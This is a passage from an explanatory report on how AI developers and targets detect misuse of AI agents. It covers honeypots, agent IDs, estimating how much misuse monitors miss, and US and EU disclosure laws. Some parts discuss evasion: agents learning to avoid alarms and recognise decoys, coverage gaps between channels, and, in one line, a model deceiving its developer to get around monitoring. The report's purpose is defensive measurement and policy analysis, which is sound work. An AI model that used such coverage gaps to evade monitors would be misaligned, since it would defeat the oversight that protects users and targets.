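Because attackers can change accounts and models, some researchers would put more effort into protecting potential targets. A hospital's security team can detect an intruder copying patient records whether the intruder uses Claude, a stolen key or an open-weight model. The hospital also knows whether it hired anyone to test its systems, which the model developer often can't tell.

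Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that detection should be a priority because even small improvements can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. Suppose an agent needs 20 attempts to get through a company's defences. If the company has an independent 5% chance of noticing each attempt, the agent goes unnoticed 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If the chance is 10%, the figure falls to 12%. Real attempts aren't independent, and an agent that learns what sets off alarms will get better at avoiding them.

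One of their proposals is to build honeypots designed for agents. A honeypot is a decoy, such as a fake database, that employees have no reason to open. It reduces the base-rate problem that developers face, because a much larger share of the activity on a decoy is suspicious. It can also reveal how attacking agents behave when no developer is monitoring them. But it detects only attackers who touch it, and agents may learn to recognise decoys.

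Defending targets has serious weaknesses too. Agents can change their methods more often than human attackers do, which makes them harder to recognise from past attacks. GTG-20006 tested its malware against security products and stopped victims' computers from receiving security updates. Agents may also attack so many organisations at once that security teams can't keep up with the alerts, so Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend using AI to sort the alerts. Many targets have no security team, and a small charity can't watch its network as closely as a bank can. The 200 companies whose data ShinyHunters affiliates took from a software provider could have done little about it from their own networks.

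Targets also see only their own part of an attack, so one spread over 50 companies and three AI developers may look minor to each of them. To combine what each one sees, Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, through which AI developers, cloud companies and others would share warnings and coordinate their responses. Companies would have to agree on what to share, and privacy laws and commercial interests could hinder this.

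#### Banks

Some targets have started to restrict agents. *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* (Tom's Hardware, October 2026) reported, citing Axios, that several large banks had found agents accessing customers' accounts and sometimes attempting transactions. Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo are among the institutions blocking agents and changing their terms of service.

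Many of these agents may be working for the account's owner, who has given them a login. Banks can't easily tell a customer from an agent, or an agent following instructions from one that has exceeded them. But a bank has information that an AI developer lacks, such as the customer's usual payments and the account about to receive the money. It can also hold a suspicious payment and phone the customer, whichever model the agent uses. New terms of service won't deter a fraudster, and blocking all agents would stop customers from using them for ordinary banking.

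### Agents that identify themselves

Websites could distinguish agents more easily if the agents identified themselves. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose agent IDs, which are digital credentials that an agent presents to each service it uses. An ID would have a number that stays the same between visits, ideally with cryptographic protection against forgery. It would also include details such as who developed the agent, who hosts it, who authorised it and what it may do. A registry would issue the IDs, verify them and cancel them when necessary. Some current schemes do less. Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth, for example, shows which organisation an agent represents but doesn't distinguish one agent from another.

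In the earlier example, a thief used a haulage company's key to attack a hotel chain. The chain might notice an agent copying guest records but not know whose it was. An ID would let the chain report the agent to its developer, which could find the session, cancel the key and look for other targets. The ID would probably name the haulage company instead of the thief, but the chain would then know whom to warn. Neither the chain nor the developer could connect the theft to the key so easily on its own.

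IDs are useful only if many agents carry them and many services check them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest starting with critical infrastructure, including hospitals and banks, because these organisations face serious attacks and are large enough to push developers into issuing IDs. An ID can't show that an agent is harmless, since an attacker may have hijacked the agent or lied about its purpose. Agents that attackers run on their own models will usually have no ID. A website could refuse any agent without one, but it would first have to recognise that the visitor is an agent, which the banks are already struggling to do.

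## How much misuse is missed, and who can check?

The number of accounts a developer bans doesn't show how much misuse it misses. A developer that bans 1,000 accounts for fraud may have caught 90% of the fraudsters on its service and missed about 110, or caught 1% and missed 99,000. Critics of the published evidence object that developers describe the operations they stopped but leave out the totals that would show how many they didn't stop.

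Outsiders can check some details of the cases in Anthropic's September report. For example, Anthropic published the web domains of the dating-app network, so anyone can look for traces of it. An X user's complaint about the report, quoted by Combs in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, that "Anthropic says more stuff that cannot be verified" is therefore too harsh on the individual cases. But nobody outside the company can check how many similar networks it missed. The cases also aren't a random sample, because Anthropic picked them for being notable or new.

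In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues concluded that the real-world effectiveness of safeguards was uncertain, partly because the field has few shared ways to measure it. They cite an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that report on their AI risk management under a G7 scheme. Few of the 20 disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what happened in practice.

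### The missing figures

Six figures would be most useful for showing how much misuse gets through. Developers have published related information for most of them, but it is narrower in scope.

| Missing figure | Closest published evidence | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, the share of accounts or sessions involved in misuse | Counts of bans, and case studies | Misuse that nobody detected |
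| Recall on live traffic | Claude's self-assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged | Misuse that the stronger classifier missed |
| Time to detection | Dates for a few operations, such as OpenAI's July distillation case | Operations that are still running |
| Return after a ban | Single cases, such as the virology platform that came back within days | Groups that returned unnoticed, and those that gave up |
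| Wrongful bans | Anthropic's figure of fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests stopped by its measures against reasoning theft | People who lost an account by mistake |
| Coverage of resellers and downstream products | Terms that set out which company stores what | The share of traffic in which the developer can tell one end user from another |

An average time to detection can be especially misleading because it leaves out operations that are never found. A developer that finds half of all operations within a week and never finds the rest would publish an average of less than a week. The share of operations found within a week, a month and six months would be more informative, but calculating it requires an estimate of the total number of operations.

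A monitor's recall applies only to the traffic it covers. If a monitor catches 90% of the misuse in that traffic, but half of all misuse comes through products and cloud services that the monitor doesn't cover, the developer catches 45% of the total.

### Two findings that could mean several things

Among the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned, the higher-risk share rose from about 33% to 56%. Better detection may have contributed to this rise, and could explain all of it even if the attackers didn't change. Suppose that 1,000 higher-risk and 1,000 lower-risk attackers use a service in each half-year. In the first, investigators catch 20% of the higher-risk attackers and 40% of the lower-risk ones, so they ban 200 and 400 accounts, and a third of the banned accounts are higher risk. In the second, they catch 50% of the higher-risk attackers and still 40% of the others, so they ban 500 and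 400 accounts, and the higher-risk share is 56%.

The real shift towards riskier use could also be larger than the published one, if the most dangerous attackers have become better at hiding. Anthropic could test whether improved detection explains the published shift by keeping an old version of its detectors running on new traffic. If the old version also found a growing share of high-risk accounts, improved detection could not fully explain the shift.

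Anthropic's September report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one distillation case, all of them used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, so the report contains no cyber attack that used Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

One explanation is that the safeguards worked. Zhipu's failed attempt to copy Fable's cyber abilities and its switch to an older Claude model both fit this. Another is that attackers had little opportunity. Anthropic restricted Mythos to vetted organisations and released Fable 5 to the public only in June, less than three months before the period ended. Anthropic may also have missed attackers' use of these models, or found minor cases that it didn't consider notable enough to publish.

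The short period alone makes the finding weak evidence. Even if attackers used Fable often enough for Anthropic to find an average of two cases every three months, it would find none in about 14% of three-month periods, assuming the cases arose independently.

More data could help distinguish between these explanations. If Fable's safeguards had blocked many requests from accounts that showed other signs of an attack, that would suggest the safeguards were preventing attacks. Very few such requests would suggest that attackers were staying on older models. And if testers staged attacks with Fable and Anthropic regularly failed to notice them, the absence of known cases would be weak evidence that no real attacks had occurred.

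### What the AI Agent Index found

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, is the broadest survey of what developers disclose. It covers 30 agents, including Claude Code, ChatGPT Agent and Microsoft Copilot Studio. The researchers used AI models to find 95 candidates, then kept those that were open to the public, could act with some independence, and were either widely used or made by major companies. Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, and at least one colleague reviewed every entry.

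They relied on public documents and demonstrations, and ran no safety tests. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% responded in any way, and four of the 30 offered substantive comments.

Eight of the fields concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing (running an agent in an isolated environment), risk evaluations, safety evaluations, third-party testing, benchmarks, rewards for reporting flaws, and known incidents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries in these fields across 30 agents. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. They found documented third-party testing only for Claude, ChatGPT and Codex.

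Safety entries were most often empty for agents that businesses build into their own workflows (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat agents (44%). Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, while Manus and Moonshot's agent each had information in one. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the agents operate at the highest levels of autonomy, and developers disclose a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of them.

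An agent with an empty entry may still have safeguards. Its company may test it and keep the results private. Nearly all of the agents outside China also run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose developers may screen the traffic themselves, so a few developers could check a large share of all agent use. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer warns that a safety failure in one of these models could spread to hundreds of agents, but adds that relying on so few models also creates opportunities for monitoring.

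The Index probably understates the gap on missed misuse, though, because none of its eight safety fields covers how much misuse a developer detects. A separate field on usage monitoring seems to concern tools that let customers follow their own agents, such as activity logs. Anthropic could therefore fill in every safety field for Claude Code without publishing the share of attacks it catches.

When Cambridge announced the Index's results in February 2026, the researchers had found no information for 198 of the 1,350 fields. In the version they presented in June, the number was 227. Both counts describe the situation on 31 December 2025, so the increase comes from revisions to the Index and doesn't show that companies became more secretive.

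The largest developers have published more since then. OpenAI's safety report on Astra includes results from outside testers, and Anthropic has published its study of banned accounts and its September case studies. But these companies already disclosed more than most in the Index, and their new reports reveal little about the business and browser agents that had the most empty fields there.

### Estimating what monitors miss

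#### Planted accounts

Testers can measure recall directly by staging harmless attacks from ordinary accounts, for example on a fake clinic with invented patient records, because they know which accounts are theirs. If the developer catches 40 of 50 staged attacks, the estimated recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%.

The same test can supply several of the other missing figures. Testers can record how long each attack runs before anyone stops it. After a ban, they can open another account and see how long that one lasts. They can also run authorised security tests from separate accounts to measure how often the developer bans people who have permission to run them.

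Planted accounts are useful only if they look real. Investigators shouldn't know which accounts belong to testers, and some accounts should be months old with an ordinary history. Some should reach the model through cloud services and other companies' products, because testing only the developer's own app would miss the places where the developer sees least.

The main weakness of these tests is that testers can stage only attacks they have thought of. If they base the tests on past cases, they will measure recall only on methods that investigators already know how to recognise. A result of 80% would then be closer to an upper limit on recall across all misuse than to an average.

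#### Random audits

Auditors can also read a random sample of the sessions that no monitor flagged. If a share p of those sessions is harmful, the chance of finding no harmful session in a sample of n is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true rate of misuse is 1 in 1,000 sessions, an audit of 3,000 sessions has a 5% chance of finding none. If it finds none, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. In general, finding no misuse in n sessions gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n.

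On a service with 10 million sessions a day, a limit of 1 in 1,000 would allow up to 10,000 harmful sessions a day. To bring the limit down to 100 a day, auditors would have to read 300,000 sessions and find nothing. Both limits assume that auditors recognise every harmful session they read. If they recognise only half, the limit from reading 3,000 sessions doubles to 1 in 500.

Auditors can find more missed misuse in the same amount of time by sampling sessions where misses are likely. Suppose 10,000 sessions a day score just below the threshold for a flag. If auditors read 1,000 of these at random and find two harmful ones, they can estimate that about 20 of the 10,000 are harmful. The estimate is rough because it rests on only two cases, and it doesn't cover attacks that the monitor scored far below the threshold.

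For split requests such as the supplier fraud, auditors should sample accounts instead of sessions.

#### Comparing detectors

To estimate how much misuse they miss, developers can use capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch indicates how much of the population they caught the first time.

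Suppose a developer's classifier finds 200 confirmed cases in a year, and tips from victims and other companies reveal 150. Thirty cases appear on both lists. The classifier caught 30 of the 150 cases that outsiders reported, or 20%. If it also catches 20% of all cases, then its 200 are a fifth of the total:

total = 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000

Together, the classifier and the outsiders found 320 different cases (200 + 150 − 30), so about 680 of the estimated 1,000 went undetected. Because only 30 cases overlap, the total could plausibly be between roughly 700 and 1,250, even if chance is the only source of error.

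The larger uncertainty is whether the detectors are independent. If the classifier and the outsiders both tend to find the operations that are easiest to detect, they will share more cases than independent detectors would, and the estimate will be too low. There might be another 2,000 operations that neither could detect, and the calculation would still give 1,000. If the classifier is good at detecting biological misuse and outsiders mostly report fraud, the overlap will be small and the estimate too high. False alarms also inflate the estimate. If 50 of the classifier's 200 cases were mistakes, it would fall to 750.

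Comparing two language models that read the same transcripts, as Anthropic did with Claude's self-assessment and a classifier, is a poor way to estimate how much misuse is missed, because the same wording may fool both. Reports from victims are a better second source because they don't depend on how the attacker worded the prompts.

Developers may already have some of the data needed to estimate how much misuse they miss. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists how the company learns of possible safety incidents, including through automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press. For each incident that outsiders report, OpenAI could check whether its monitors had already flagged the account. The share already flagged would be a rough measure of the monitors' recall on incidents serious enough for outsiders to notice.

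### Secrecy, privacy and cost

One reason for developers not to publish everything is that attackers read their reports too. This is partly why Anthropic redacted its 2025 safeguards report. In September, Anthropic said that sophisticated attackers continuously look for ways around its safeguards.

The risk of helping people evade detection is a good argument against some disclosures. If a developer announced that it caught 90% of fraud in its chat app and 40% through its API, fraudsters would know which to use. A single overall figure, published after a six-month delay, would help them much less. Developers could give the detailed figures to an auditor or regulator in confidence.

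Commercial pressure also discourages disclosure. A developer that admits to missing 40% of staged attacks looks worse than a competitor that publishes nothing, even if the competitor misses 80%. A company that wants to be open would have more reason to publish its results if its competitors had to run the same test.

The privacy objection applies mainly to random audits. To find a few harmful sessions, auditors would have to read thousands from customers not under suspicion, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both designed their systems to keep staff from reading such conversations. Nobody can audit sessions that a developer has deleted under zero data retention. A model could screen the sample so that auditors read only the sessions it flags, but the audit would then miss any misuse the model didn't flag. Planted accounts avoid the privacy problem because every conversation in the test belongs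 to the testers.

Audits can also be expensive. At ten minutes a session, reading 300,000 sessions takes 50,000 hours, or about 28 people working for a year. The largest developers could afford this, but a start-up that builds a browser agent on another company's model probably couldn't. Fifty staged attacks would cost far less. However, each needs a convincing account and a safe target, and the developer's investigators would spend time on cases that turned out to be tests.

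### What disclosure laws require

Three US states have passed laws on the safety of the most powerful AI models, and the EU has a code of practice that developers can follow to comply with its AI Act. All four call for developers to describe their safeguards. The reports required under the state laws don't have to include how common misuse is, what share of it monitors catch or how many bans are wrongful.

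| Law or code | Status | What developers must do about safeguards | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a framework for catastrophic risks, and a report with each new model | Describe how they use outside assessors |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish the same kind of framework and reports | Describe how they use outside assessors |
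| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Publish much the same framework and reports | Hire an independent auditor every year |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Analyse serious risks and monitor models after release | Have outsiders evaluate models, with exemptions |

#### California and New York

California's law is the model for the other two states. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it uses third parties to assess whether its safeguards work. With each new frontier model, the developer must also summarise its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

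Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that published a made-up detection rate for attacks of that severity could face penalties.

Most misuse falls outside these laws because they define "catastrophic risk" narrowly. In California and Illinois, it means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). In 2025, a criminal used Claude Code to try to extort 17 organisations, and the harm was far below these thresholds.

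Even a much larger cyber attack might not meet the definition. Apart from weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, it covers only attacks and crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, people chose the targets and approved the attacks. The definition fits an agent acting alone better than one directed by an attacker, though a lawyer could argue that a few minutes of review isn't meaningful oversight.

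Incident-reporting rules have the same limits. The California State Assembly lists four kinds of "critical safety incident": access to or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Ordinary fraud, data theft and influence campaigns fit none of these. California's emergency services office must publish a yearly report on incidents, but even a complete report would contain little about everyday misuse, and according to Mayer Brown (2025) its information will be anonymised and aggregated.

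The final version of New York's law requires frameworks and transparency reports identical to California's and defines catastrophic risk in the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Levi and colleagues give New York's threshold as 100 people, which may come from an earlier version. The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals and replaces the 2025 wording.

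Developers in New York do have less time to report incidents, 72 hours compared with 15 days in California (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). New York also differs on supervision, because a new office in its Department of Financial Services can write rules under the RAISE Act. The state may therefore be able to ask for more detail later without passing another law.

#### Illinois

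Of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles auditors to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the developer can restrict what auditors copy or write down and require them to work on its premises. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it.

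The auditor has to determine whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and reports, and assess the developer's internal controls. This differs from measuring whether the safeguards work. If a framework says that the developer monitors for cyber attacks, an auditor can confirm that the monitor exists, that someone is in charge of it and that staff follow the procedure, but the developer could pass even if the monitor misses most attacks.

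A developer could make the audit more useful by committing to tests in its framework. If it promised to stage 50 attacks a year and report the results to senior managers, the auditor would have to check that it had done so. But Levi and colleagues note that violations can cost up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, so a cautious lawyer might advise the developer to promise little, which would leave the auditor less to check.

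#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse of agents, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, but the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires extensive measures against it. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the work on the code's safety chapter, which commits companies that sign it to analysing each serious risk, including by monitoring their models after release.

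The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, but an encyclopaedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes two exemptions. A developer can skip outside evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. Whether a model counts as similarly safe depends partly on its benchmark performance, which would reveal little about how well the developer investigates misuse.

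European regulators may be able to learn more than the public can. From 2 August 2026, the European Commission can request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission could ask developers for their detection rates, though developers might never have measured them.

#### OpenAI's framework

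OpenAI wrote its framework to satisfy both California's law and the EU code. The section on safeguards lists classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations, but gives no detection rate for any of them. This omission matters most for influence campaigns, because OpenAI says monitoring after release may address that risk better than testing a model beforehand. Protection against these campaigns therefore depends mostly on how well the monitoring works.

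Frameworks like these could still improve practice, since a company that describes its safeguards publicly can be embarrassed if it neglects them. But Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found AI companies kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently, which is a reason to have someone check whether they follow their frameworks.

### What outsiders have tested

Most published outside tests, including those of Astra and of Anthropic's classifiers, measure whether an attacker can get a model to help. In a study that Bengio and colleagues describe, a crowd of testers produced more than 60,000 successful prompt injections. According to developers' own figures for models released up to July 2025, attackers with ten tries succeeded about half the time. Those models are now old, and prompt injection is a different problem from deliberate misuse.

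Outsiders can test whether a model helps with misuse or refuses, because they see its response. Testing what the developer does afterwards is much harder. If a tester's account stays open for a month, the tester can't tell whether the developer missed the attack, flagged it and decided it was harmless, or is still collecting evidence. A tester who loses the account may not learn which session caused the ban.

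Outside testers therefore need the developer's permission, because staging an attack breaks the rules of the service and they could lose their real accounts as well as the planted ones. After the test, they also need to see the developer's records of which sessions were flagged, when, and what the reviewers concluded. The records of the planted accounts would be enough, so the developer would not have to share any customer's data.

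Staufer and colleagues found that 18 of 30 agents were covered by programmes for reporting security flaws. These programmes often set out what testers may do. Developers could also let testers stage misuse and pay them for attacks that go unnoticed. No developer appears to have published results from an outside test of detection, account linking and bans together.
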